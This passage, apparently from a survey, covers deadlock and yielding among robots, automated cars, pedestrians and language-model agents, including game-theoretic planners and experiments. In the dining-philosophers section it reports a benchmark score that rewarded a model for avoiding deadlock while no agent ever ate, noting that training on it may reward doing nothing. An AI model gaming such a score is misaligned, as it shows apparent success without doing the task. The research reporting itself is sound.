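Two robots can divide the responsibility for avoiding each other unequally, such as 80% and 20%, as long as the shares add up to 100%. An 80/20 split amounts to a priority rule. If each robot does only 20% of the avoiding, they are still on a collision course after their first adjustments. A person who does nothing to avoid the robot causes a similar shortfall. A robot that does half the avoiding then reaches half the necessary sideways speed in the first planning cycle and three quarters by the second, so its cycles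 must be short for it to catch up in time.

### When two safe controllers cancel out

A control barrier function measures how far a system is from being unsafe, and the controller limits how fast that margin may shrink. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, studied robots that must stay at least a distance $D_s$ apart. For two robots at distance $d$, the function is $h = d^2 - D_s^2$, and the controllers must ensure that

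$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where the designer sets $\gamma$. Each robot has a preferred velocity, directed at its goal, and adopts the permitted velocity closest to it. When the robots share the limit equally, neither may approach the other faster than

$$\frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - D_s^2)}{4d}.$$

With a minimum distance of 0.5 metres and $\gamma$ set to 1 per second, the limit is 0.47 metres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart, 0.19 at 1 metre and 0.05 at 0.6 metres. If each robot's goal lies beyond the other robot on the same line, both slow towards a standstill half a metre apart. Neither turns aside, because the limit applies only to movement towards the other robot, and the permitted velocity closest to driving straight ahead is a slower one in the same direction.

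Grover and colleagues proved that this deadlock happens however strongly each controller drives its robot towards the goal. Making one robot more aggressive doesn't help, because the same limit applies to its approach. In the deadlock, the pull towards each robot's goal exactly balances the push away from the other robot. The two robots are then at the edge of what the controllers count as safe, and the controllers keep them there by stopping them.

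Three Khepera robots also stalled in a laboratory test, and the researchers had to free them by hand. A small push can end such a deadlock, but the robots may fall back into it. Grover and colleagues therefore designed controllers that provably take the robots out of the deadlock and on to their goals, and tested these controllers on groups of two and three. Larger groups are harder to analyse because the number of possible deadlocked arrangements grows combinatorially.

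*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) describes another approach, in which the controller acts before the robots stall. It slightly changes their speeds, enough to break the symmetry, and leaves their paths unchanged.

### Making a small difference grow

Real meetings are rarely perfectly symmetric, because one robot is usually a few millimetres closer or a fraction of a second earlier. A controller can amplify such differences until they settle who goes where. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, did this with a method called opinion dynamics. The robot's "opinion" $z$ is a number that is positive when it favours passing on the left, negative when it favours the right, and zero when it is undecided. If a person walks straight at the robot and the robot has no built-in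 preference, the opinion changes according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -r z + u \tanh(\alpha z).$$

The constant $r$ pulls the opinion back to zero, $\alpha$ sets how strongly the opinion reinforces itself, and the "attention" $u$ rises as the person gets nearer. When $z$ is close to zero, the equation is approximately $dz/dt = (\alpha u - r)z$. A slight leaning therefore fades while $u$ is below $r/\alpha$, but grows once $u$ exceeds that value, and the robot commits to a side. With the settings from one series of trials, $u$ crosses this threshold when the person is about 6.3 metres away.

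In 90 trials, a robot and a person started face to face in an uncluttered laboratory. The person had instructions to go straight, bear left or bear right, and the robot had a bias to the left, a bias to the right or none. The unbiased robot always picked a side. When the robot's bias conflicted with the person's direction, it started toward the side it was biased toward and then switched. It passed closest to people who ignored it. Making it turn more sharply gave them more room but lengthened its path by at least 4% on average.

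The person doesn't have to follow the robot's algorithm or even respond, which is an advantage over reciprocal velocity obstacles. But the robot needed room to go around the person, and it got the person's exact position from a motion-capture system.

*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, October 2026) extended the idea to groups of robots that change their speed but keep to their paths. Each robot uses the others' positions and velocities to estimate which will reach a shared space first. A robot with a slight lead speeds up relative to the other, which increases its lead until the order is clear. In effect, the first to arrive goes first, and the robots don't have to announce or separately agree on the order.

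In 250 simulated runs with 4 to 32 robots, every robot reached its goal and kept the required distance. Six real robots also crossed a room twice, from starting positions that differed between runs by 0.8 to 2.5 centimetres per robot. One robot passed first in one run and last in the other.

Sinhmar and colleagues proved that their method prevents collisions, deadlock and livelock, but the proof requires every robot to use it. The proof also excludes head-on meetings, where Grover and colleagues' robots always stall, because two robots on the same line can't get past each other by changing speed, so at least one has to change path. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (Alghamdi and Park, 2025) uses opinion dynamics to bring all the robots to the same strategy for getting through a corridor.

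### Waiting for the worst case

When a single planner controls all the robots, it can prevent deadlock by setting the order in which they act, but caution may still slow the robots down. *Multi-Robot Multi-Goal Motion Planning with Stochastic Skills* (Schnyder, Hartmann and Coros, October 2026) compares conservative and reactive planning in simulation. In its tasks, one robot does something that takes an unpredictable amount of time, such as picking up an object, while the planner steers the other robots around it.

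The conservative planner produces a fixed timetable. It simulates the busy robot's task many times, keeps the other robots clear of every simulated outcome at each moment, and allows for the longest duration. The reactive planner chooses the other robots' next movements based on where the busy robot actually is.

In three tasks on a flat surface, reactive planning cut the average finishing time by 8.1%, 13.3% and 43.4%. The largest saving came when two robots needed to visit the same central point, because the conservative timetable kept one robot waiting even after it had finished early. In a later simulation, robot arms stacked eight objects, with each pick lasting either one or three seconds.

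| Median finishing time, successful runs | Conservative | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task order, 2 arms | 61.4 s | 46.6 s |
| Fixed task order, 3 arms | 61.5 s | 48.8 s |
| Fixed task order, 4 arms | 62.6 s | 50.7 s |
| Flexible task order, 2 arms | 47.4 s | 47.7 s |
| Flexible task order, 3 arms | 46.8 s | 56.0 s |
| Flexible task order, 4 arms | 52.9 s | 57.7 s |

With a fixed order, reactive planning saved 19% to 24%, although the planner took roughly five times as long to find its first plan. With a flexible order, its advantage disappeared and it became less reliable, completing 59% to 89% of attempted runs, compared with 80% to 100% for the conservative planner. Worst-case timing was wasteful in the simpler problems, but reactive plans were too difficult to compute well in the harder ones. A reactive plan needs a workable continuation for every way the task might unfold, whereas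 a conservative plan needs only one route that works.

### Language-model agents that wait

Software agents that share files or tools can also block one another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computing. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, each holds one and waits for another.

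When the philosophers all acted at the same time, the share of runs that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. When the philosophers took turns, most models never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 stalled in 60% of its 20 runs. In the stalled runs, its agents chose to wait about 36% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute these stalls to too much waiting rather than to every philosopher holding one fork.

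They then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all the philosophers acting at once:

| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 30 | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before acting | 26 of 30 | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0 of 20 | 0.56 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at times | 0 of 20 | 0.28 |
| Rule for which fork to take first, by seat number | 0 of 20 | 0.73 |

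These results fit the example of the two robots at the door. Varying the timing breaks the symmetry but uses up turns, while a shared rule breaks it immediately. The rule produced the most meals but distributed them least evenly. A single round of messages probably fails because the agents all announce their plans at once and can't adjust to each other's messages.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that newer models still deadlocked in a related test with shuffled turns. Over 30 runs, the deadlock rates were 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small 24B avoided deadlock in 83% of runs, but none of its philosophers ever ate. It still scored 0.83, close to the best model's 0.87, because the scoring gave a full point for avoiding deadlock even if no one ate.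 Training agents on such a score may reward them for doing nothing.

*When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that teams of agents are significantly more prone than single agents to getting stuck in circular dependencies on programming tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another. A coordinator can detect these loops. In *SyncPlan* (2026), the software draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for, and makes a new plan whenever the arrows form a loop.

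Agents without a coordinator can try to resolve a conflict by guessing the same answer. Sinishaw and colleagues gave copies of one language model the same description of a conflict between robots and asked each copy separately which robot should have the disputed goal. Across 8,511 conflicts, the copies agreed on the first attempt 61% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. With each of the seven models, teams of robots finished an average of 0.3 to 2.8 steps sooner than under the lowest-number rule. Different models may find it harder to agree with each other, but the researchers didn't test this. When the copies disagreed, they waited one step and tried again. If they still disagreed, a random draw decided the answer after one more step, so no conflict could delay the robots indefinitely.

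## How people respond to a machine that always yields

A machine that yields to everyone avoids standoffs, but people may learn to count on it yielding. If pedestrians know that a driverless car will stop whenever they step in front of it, they have little reason to wait, and on a busy street the car may hardly move.

Some researchers also call this the freezing robot problem, but it has a different cause from the freezing described earlier. Here the planner has a usable path but gives it up whenever someone else wants it.

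### When stepping out pays

Suppose a pedestrian would save time worth $v$ by stepping out in front of a car, and would lose $C$ if the car hit them. If $p$ is the chance that the car doesn't stop, stepping out pays when

$$v > pC.$$

(Strictly, the left side should be $(1-p)v$, because the pedestrian saves time only if the car stops, but this hardly matters when $p$ is small.)

Suppose, for illustration, that stepping out would save the pedestrian ten seconds, and that they would give up a million seconds, about twelve days, to avoid being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile if $p$, the chance that the car fails to stop, is below 1 in 100,000. If $p$ is zero, stepping out is worthwhile however little time it saves. The pedestrian acts on their own estimate of $p$, which may be far from the truth.

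*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary of a journal article printed in 2018, treats crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car has no such driver and obeys the law, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity".

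Millard-Ball expects automated cars that always yield to be slow in dense city centres, and compares the ride to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Automated cars might also cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more street space.

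The second option shows that the car's loss is often someone else's gain. A pedestrian who uses a crossing where the law gives them priority isn't exploiting the car, even if they would have waited for a human driver.

Millard-Ball's argument also requires that the car has room to brake. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, offer a way to work out when it does. A car moving at speed $u$, with reaction time $t$ and tyre friction $\mu$, can stop within

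$$ut + \frac{u^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A pedestrian walking at speed $s$ can get clear of a car of width $w$ if the car is at least $wu/s$ away. Between these two distances, the pedestrian depends on the car to brake, and the car is able to. The table assumes a reaction time of half a second, friction of 0.7, a car 1.8 metres wide and a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second.

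| Car's speed | Distance the car needs to stop | Distance at which the pedestrian can get clear unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.0 m | 7.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 9.2 m | 10.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 21.0 m | 17.9 m |

A pedestrian who steps out six metres in front of a car travelling at 20 km/h forces it to brake and is not hurt. At 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time for anyone close enough to need it to brake. Pedestrians who exploit a car's caution are therefore mainly a problem for slow vehicles. A car that keeps wide margins is easier to exploit, because it also brakes for people who would have crossed safely anyway.

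### Sequential chicken

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a meeting between a pedestrian and a car as a series of small decisions. The two approach the same point along tracks divided into squares. Each turn, they simultaneously choose whether to go slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). They can't steer, stop or signal. Going slowly loses time, but arriving together is far worse for both.

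Write $V(y,x)$ for the expected results for the two players when the car is $y$ squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is $x$ squares from it. The solution works backwards from the crossing point:

$$V(y,x)=\operatorname{value}\begin{bmatrix}V(y-1,x-1) & V(y-1,x-2)\\ V(y-2,x-1) & V(y-2,x-2)\end{bmatrix}$$

The rows are the car's two choices and the columns are the pedestrian's. "Value" means what each player can expect in equilibrium, when neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

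In a later version, from *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), the players collide if both are on square 0 or 1, where square 0 is the crossing point. Suppose both are three squares away. If both go fast, they reach square 1 together and collide. If both go slowly, they reach square 2, from which every combination of moves ends in a collision. They avoid a collision only if one goes fast and the other slowly. Because a collision is so much worse than a short delay, each goes slowly with a probability just under one half, and they collide about half the time.

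Most meetings never get that close. On earlier turns, one player may slow down while the other does not, and then the other goes first and both move fast. The chance that neither has given way shrinks each turn but never reaches zero. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategies for both players must leave some chance of a collision. If the car goes slowly on every turn, the pedestrian's best reply is always to go fast, and the car never goes first.

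The danger in the last few squares comes partly from the rule that nobody can stop, which the researchers adopted to keep the game finite. A real car could stop and avoid the collision, but it would still lose every contest.

### Penalties milder than a collision

By the crossing inequality, the car deters a pedestrian only if $p$ is at least $v/C$. If the pedestrian would save ten seconds by crossing and lose the equivalent of a million seconds if hit, the car must fail to stop at least once in 100,000 times to deter them. At that rate, if a million people stepped out anyway, the cars would hit about ten of them.

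Human drivers pose this threat by accident, when they are drunk or distracted, but a company would have to program it deliberately. Camara and Fox call this solution unethical. They add that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated, and so as murder rather than manslaughter. Engineers also have a professional duty to keep the public safe, and there is almost no precedent for building something to harm people, even if others benefit.

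Camara and Fox answer that the mathematics works with any penalty the pedestrian wants to avoid. A penalty worth $d$ that follows with probability $r$ deters the pedestrian if $rd > v$. If a blast of the horn is as unpleasant as losing 15 seconds, sounding it every time is enough to deter a pedestrian when ten seconds are at stake. Camara and Fox mention horns, jets of water and publicly displaying the offender's picture as possibilities. They also cite reports that Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers.

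They develop the option of discomfort, in which a vehicle keeps edging forward into a pedestrian's personal space without touching them. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided this space into zones, including an intimate zone up to 0.45 metres and a personal zone up to 1.2 metres. Camara and Fox calculated the distances at which a pedestrian has to trust an approaching vehicle to slow down. For a vehicle moving at walking pace, the result matched the size of Hall's wider "social" zone to within 4%.

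This makes the threat less violent but doesn't settle the objection. Camara and Fox acknowledge that it is unclear whether even small deliberate harms are legal. A horn or a close approach also punishes people who aren't exploiting the vehicle, such as a child who hasn't seen it. Part of the discomfort presumably comes from fear of being hit, so it may fade once people learn that the vehicle always stops just short of them.

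Soni and Fox ran the first trial of sequential chicken with a real automated vehicle. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a one-seat vehicle that never exceeded 0.2 metres per second. They had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match the vehicle. The vehicle moved at full or half speed according to the game model, which treated a collision as equivalent to losing 100 seconds. A person on board could cut the power at any time.

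When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. People became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts, but almost everyone yielded within the last metre, where the model predicts that about half would. There were three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator.

The model fitted best when it treated a collision as no worse for the participants than a three-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people trusted the operator to step in, or that they were avoiding the small discomfort of a close pass rather than an injury. Camara and Fox report a similar figure from pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory, but in virtual reality their participants treated a collision as almost infinitely bad. These estimates are too far apart for designers to use in calculating how strong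 a deterrent should be. The trial also had no comparison with a vehicle that always yields, so it doesn't show how much progress the game-playing gained.

### Do people know that the car will stop?

The exploitation argument depends on pedestrians being confident that $p$ is close to zero. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people living in American cities with driverless cars, nearly all of whom encountered the cars regularly. One interviewee said, "I don't want to get hit by a car." Twenty said they were unsure whether the cars had detected them, 19 described being more cautious around the cars, and 17 said they waited to let the car pass.

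Ten of the 52 interviewees mentioned taking advantage of self-driving cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or stepping in front of them. One enjoyed bluffing the cars by stepping off the kerb at the last second. A cyclist rode slower and slower in front of a car to see what would happen, until the car stopped completely. These figures count the people who brought up a subject in open-ended interviews, so they don't show how often anyone did it. Seven interviewees came from an online forum about self-driving cars, whose members probably know more than most people about how the cars behave.

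Other research also finds that people are cautious. *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, a summary by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, concludes that pedestrians and cyclists seem more cautious about crossing in front of self-driving vehicles than in front of conventional ones, because they aren't yet sure the vehicle will see them and stop. The survey *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* found the same among pedestrians in all but one of its scenarios.

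This caution may not last. Each safe encounter gives a pedestrian more evidence that the car will stop, so someone who waited at first may later cross without waiting. None of these studies followed the same people over time, so they can't show whether this happens.

Virtual reality studies have the opposite bias, partly because participants can't be injured. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) warns that participants may also step straight into the road because they expect the car always to stop for them.

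### Laws, norms and onlookers

Even a pedestrian who is certain that the car will stop may have other reasons to wait. If stepping out carries a chance $r$ of a punishment that costs $F$, the inequality becomes

$$v > pC + rF,$$

and stepping out no longer always pays when $p$ is zero. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, tested this in virtual reality. Thirty-six people, mostly young, delivered pizzas across a busy street for points. A gap of about three seconds opened in the traffic, and the next vehicle was either automated or had a human driver. The researchers told participants that automated cars always stopped and that human drivers might not.

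After allowing for differences between participants, the team estimated that people crossed in front of the automated car 73% of the time and in front of the human driver 26% of the time. When a second analysis kept only the human drivers who would stop if the participant signalled to them, the figures were 71% and 72%. Şahin and colleagues conclude that people respond to the risk, not to the automation. This fits the inequality, but crossing after a driver has agreed to stop isn't quite the same as forcing a car to brake.

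A police officer at the roadside, who caught offenders half the time, reduced crossing in front of automated cars by 36 percentage points. Participants who were caught lost only the points for that delivery. A mother and child waiting at the kerb made almost no difference overall, though most participants said they would follow the rules in front of children in real traffic. When another pedestrian walked out first, crossing rose from 38% to 74%, but that pedestrian also stopped the traffic, so following was safe.

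The exact percentages probably don't carry over to real streets. The researchers told participants that being hit would end the game and lose them their bonus of about two euros. Still, the results show that a small, uncertain penalty can restrain people who have nothing to fear from the car.

### What drivers and cyclists do

Drivers are better protected than pedestrians if they misjudge a car's response, so they might be expected to be more likely to exploit a car that always yields. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in recordings made by the robotaxi company Waymo's cars. They compared 706 lane changes by human drivers in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in front of a nearby human-driven vehicle.

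| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical gap was two metres shorter ahead of the Waymo car, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Among cases with similar speeds, it was still 1.7 metres shorter. But the tightest gaps, under five metres, were less common ahead of the Waymo car, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers feel free to take any space they like.

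Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers are exploiting the car, while others see it as less risky because it brakes reliably. They regard the higher speeds as support for exploitation. However, the driver cutting in was typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, and in 91% of cases the Waymo car wasn't closing on the vehicle ahead. A short gap that is growing is less dangerous than one that is shrinking, and drivers may accept it for that reason alone. The researchers also acknowledge that the extra space the Waymo car leaves ahead may affect the gaps, and that traffic density may differ between the groups. The study doesn't compare how often drivers cut in per opportunity, which would be a more direct test.

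One robotaxi user in China, interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), complained that the car doesn't dare compete for a lane and that "other cars dare to cut in front of it".

Alozi and Hussein (2024), in *How do active road users act around autonomous vehicles?*, analysed 1,492 hours of real trips and found that cyclists were less cautious than pedestrians around automated cars. The cars usually slowed down and kept their distance, but they sometimes moved inconsistently, which led cyclists and pedestrians to take risky evasive action. Alozi and Hussein didn't compare these reactions with behaviour around human drivers. They also left out every encounter in which the car's test driver intervened, which may have removed some of the boldest behaviour.

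Surveys of intentions are weaker evidence. *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (2020) surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea with a new eleven-item questionnaire on their intention to bully automated vehicles. The answers can help identify who is inclined to do this, but some drivers may never act on the inclination they report, and others may bully the vehicles without having admitted that they would.

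The inclination also varies between drivers. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver. Moderate drivers were not, but they were more inclined to behave aggressively towards automated cars than towards human drivers. Defensive drivers showed no difference on either measure. Even if only one person in twenty takes advantage of a car that never contests a gap, the chance that at least one does so is 79% on a trip where the car meets thirty people. One such encounter may delay the car by only a few seconds, however, and none of these studies observed the near-standstill that follows if everyone exploits the car at every opportunity.

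## Planning with a model of how others will react

A car has to merge into a dense lane of traffic where no gap will be wide enough unless a driver slows down to let it in. A planner that predicts the traffic before choosing the car's movements can't find this opening, because its forecast stays the same whatever the car does. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, point out that such a forecast amounts to assuming that nobody will react to the car.

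Predicting first and planning second means solving

$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} J_R(u_R, \hat u_H),$$

where $u_R$ is a sequence of movements for the robot, $J_R$ is its cost to the robot, and $\hat u_H$ is a fixed forecast of what the human will do. To make use of people's reactions, the planner has to replace $\hat u_H$ with something that depends on $u_R$. The joint model from the Caltech cafeteria does this by predicting the robot and the crowd together. Game-theoretic planning gives each agent a cost of its own and works out what each will choose, given that the others are choosing too.

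To compare the methods, suppose each outcome of the merge carries a penalty. The car's penalty is 10 if it waits for a natural gap, 1 if it merges now and the driver behind the gap yields, and 1,000 if it merges now and the driver doesn't yield. The driver's penalty is 3 for yielding, 0 for keeping going while the car waits, and, like the car's, 1,000 for a collision.

### The robot leads and the person responds

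In a leader-follower game, the robot acts and the human picks the best response:

$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} J_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\min_{u_H} J_H(u_R, u_H).$$

For each of the car's options, the planner works out how the driver would respond. If the car merges, the driver loses 3 by yielding or 1,000 by not yielding, so the driver yields and the car loses 1. If the car waits, it loses 10, so it merges. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the driver is looking at a phone.

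He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, use a variant in which the follower doesn't know what the leader will do and prepares for the worst. In terms of costs, the follower chooses

$$u_f^* = \arg\min_{u_f} \max_{u_l} J_f(u_l, u_f),$$

and the leader chooses

$$u_l^* = \arg\min_{u_l} \max_{u_f \in U_f^*} J_l(u_l, u_f),$$

where $U_f^*$ is the set of the follower's best choices. The follower is thus an agent with a conservative policy, and the leader is an agent that takes advantage of it. Either driver can hold either role, and both may try to lead at once.

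In this version, a human driver can also change roles. The driver watches the automated car, judges whether it is leading or following, and switches to the opposite role with some probability. The car's planner uses Bayes' rule to estimate the driver's current role from the driver's movements. It then looks for a trajectory that will persuade the driver to follow. Each candidate plan covers four cases, because the driver may be leading or following now and may be doing either later. A chance constraint requires at least a 98% probability that the cars stay 7.5 metres apart throughout the next five seconds.

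He and colleagues simulated two cars approaching an intersection, each about 20 metres from the point where their paths meet. The first car to reach a line on the road had priority. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

| Driver's starting role | Driver's actual chance of switching | Chance the planner assumed | Automated car went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
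| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |

When the automated car used the plain leader-follower model instead, it never went first against a driver who started as leader, so the persuasion worked on these simulated drivers. No run broke the safety limit.

The sharp drop between 0.98 and 0.95 comes from the chance constraint, as He and colleagues acknowledge. At 0.95, the planner allows for a 5% chance that the driver will insist on leading. This exceeds its 2% risk limit, so the car, which usually goes first at 0.98, gives way every time. The car's behavior therefore depends on a difference of three percentage points in a number that nobody has measured on a real road.

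Overestimating the driver's willingness to yield had much less effect, but this was a mild test because the simulated driver reconsiders repeatedly. A driver who switches with probability 0.3 each time has an 83% chance of switching within five opportunities. The results would probably be worse with a driver who decided at the start never to yield.

### Each responds to the other

A Nash equilibrium, the kind used to solve sequential chicken, has no leader. Each agent's strategy is the best available given all the others:

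$$s_i^* = \arg\min_{s_i} J_i(s_1^*, \dots, s_i, \dots, s_N^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

When the planner checks whether the robot could do better, it holds everyone else's strategy fixed. In the leader-follower form, changing the robot's plan also changes the human's response.

This matters in the merge, which has two equilibria. Either the car merges and the driver yields, or the car waits and the driver keeps going, and neither can do better by changing its action alone. A leader-follower planner always selects the first equilibrium because it is better for the car. A Nash planner has to choose between them, and if the driver is acting on the other one, the two may collide or both wait. The robots at the doorway had the same problem when they had no rule for who goes first.

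Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, count a 2018 study by Sadigh and colleagues among the pioneering uses of game theory in this field. That study modelled an automated car and a human-driven car as players whose best actions depend on each other. Sun and colleagues object that the methods that followed are too assertive when each strategy is a single definite path, because the robot expects people to walk exactly where the solution places them, and people are more variable than that. They also object that the calculations are slow. ALGAMES, a fast general-purpose solver, took 50 milliseconds with two agents and 509 with four, too long for a robot that has to replan several times a second in a crowd.

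### A distribution over paths

In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a probability distribution over possible paths, so the robot can plan for a person who will probably pass on one side but might pass on the other.

Sun and colleagues' method, Bayesian Recursive Nash Equilibrium (BRNE), starts with a distribution $p_i'$ for each agent. This describes where the agent would go if nobody else were there. Each agent then looks for a distribution $p_i$ that minimises

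$$J_i = \mathbb{E}[r] + D(p_i \,\|\, p_i').$$

The first term is the agent's expected risk of colliding with the others. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution departs from the original one. An agent therefore trades safety against going where it wanted to go. The best distribution has a simple form:

$$p_i(s) \;\propto\; p_i'(s)\, e^{-\bar r_i(s)},$$

where $\bar r_i(s)$ is the expected risk of path $s$, given everyone else's current distributions. This has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the original intention as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. BRNE applies the formula to each agent in turn and repeats until the distributions stop changing.

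Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor, and each can pass along the north wall or the south wall. The risk is 3 if both choose the same wall and 0 otherwise. The robot starts with a 60% preference for the north wall, and the person has no preference. (The numbers are invented.)

In the first round, the robot's distribution doesn't change, because the person is equally likely to be on either side. The person's expected risk is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 along the north wall and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 along the south. The formula multiplies the person's two probabilities of 0.5 by $e^{-1.8} = 0.165$ and $e^{-1.2} = 0.301$. Rescaling the products to add up to one gives the person a 35% chance of taking the north wall. The robot then responds to this change, and so on.

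| Round | Robot takes the north wall | Person takes the north wall |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 2 | 78% | 16% |
| 3 | 92% | 7% |
| Final | 95% | 6% |

The chance that both choose the same wall falls from 50% to 10%. The method amplifies a slight preference, much as opinion dynamics does, but its prediction of the person's choice always remains uncertain.

The robot computes all this before it moves. The person takes no part in the negotiation and may not intend what the robot assumes.

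Sun and colleagues proved that the rounds converge to an equilibrium, and that the total expected risk falls by at least as much as the agents, in total, depart from their original intentions. They call the equilibrium "global" because no agent could do better with any other distribution, but there can be more than one. The corridor has another, in which the robot takes the south wall with probability 89% and the person takes the north wall with probability 91%. If the person acted on that equilibrium while the robot acted on the first, they would probably head for the same wall.

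Real paths are curves, so the robot works with samples. It draws a few hundred possible paths for each agent. A person's paths are scattered around a straight walk at constant speed, and the robot's own are scattered around a route to its goal. The formula changes the weight of each path, and the robot follows the weighted average of its own. Averaging a path along the north wall with one along the south wall gives a path down the middle, so the method relies on most of the weight having settled on one side.

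### Tests of the mixed-strategy planner

BRNE took 4, 7 and 11 milliseconds with two, three and four agents, respectively. With four agents, it was more than forty times as fast as ALGAMES, but the comparison is rough because Sun and colleagues took the ALGAMES times from its developers' own test at a road intersection.

In 100 simulated trials, a robot and five pedestrians crossed a circle 6 metres wide. The pedestrians used ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule from the same family as reciprocal velocity obstacles. Sun and colleagues counted a collision whenever two agents' centres came within 0.6 metres of each other. BRNE collided in 18% of trials, and a planner trained by machine learning collided in 15%. A robot that also used ORCA never collided, though it took an average of 10.1 seconds, compared with 8.3 for BRNE. That robot had the advantage of using the same rule as the pedestrians,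 but the results still don't support the team's statement that BRNE consistently outperforms the other methods.

BRNE did better in a test with recorded pedestrians. The robot had to cross scenes from Zurich and Cyprus datasets in 33 episodes, which averaged 44 pedestrians each. "Stuck" in the table means the robot failed to arrive within 60 seconds or hit a fixed obstacle.

| Planner | Collisions with pedestrians | Times stuck | Average time to goal |
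|---|---|---|---|
| BRNE | 1 | 0 | 19.0 s |
| BRNE's route-finder alone | 37 | 0 | 17.7 s |
| Social force model | 1 | 1 | 15.9 s |
| ORCA | 15 | 1 | 22.1 s |
| Learned planner (CADRL) | 40 | 1 | 15.1 s |
| Planner that ignores pedestrians | 64 | 1 | 16.1 s |

Adding BRNE to a route-finder that ignores people removed 36 of its 37 collisions and lengthened trips by 1.3 seconds. The team attributes the remaining collision to a flaw in the data that made a pedestrian appear directly in front of the robot. The social force model, a much older method that treats people as if they pushed one another apart, was equally safe and three seconds faster, but got stuck once.

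The recorded pedestrians couldn't react to the robot, so BRNE planned for cooperation that never came. Its low collision count suggests that frequent replanning can compensate when people don't make room, but is not evidence that people do make room for robots.

Sun and colleagues also ran BRNE on a four-legged robot in a 3-by-9-metre space in an atrium. The robot completed ten crossings among four to ten people without colliding or freezing, at a nominal speed of half a metre per second. It could model at most five agents at a time and planned two seconds ahead. The team had told participants to treat the robot "as a walking person or dog". They tested no other planner for comparison and present the runs as a demonstration. In the cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues compared several planners among diners who had been given no instructions.

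### When a planner overestimates its influence

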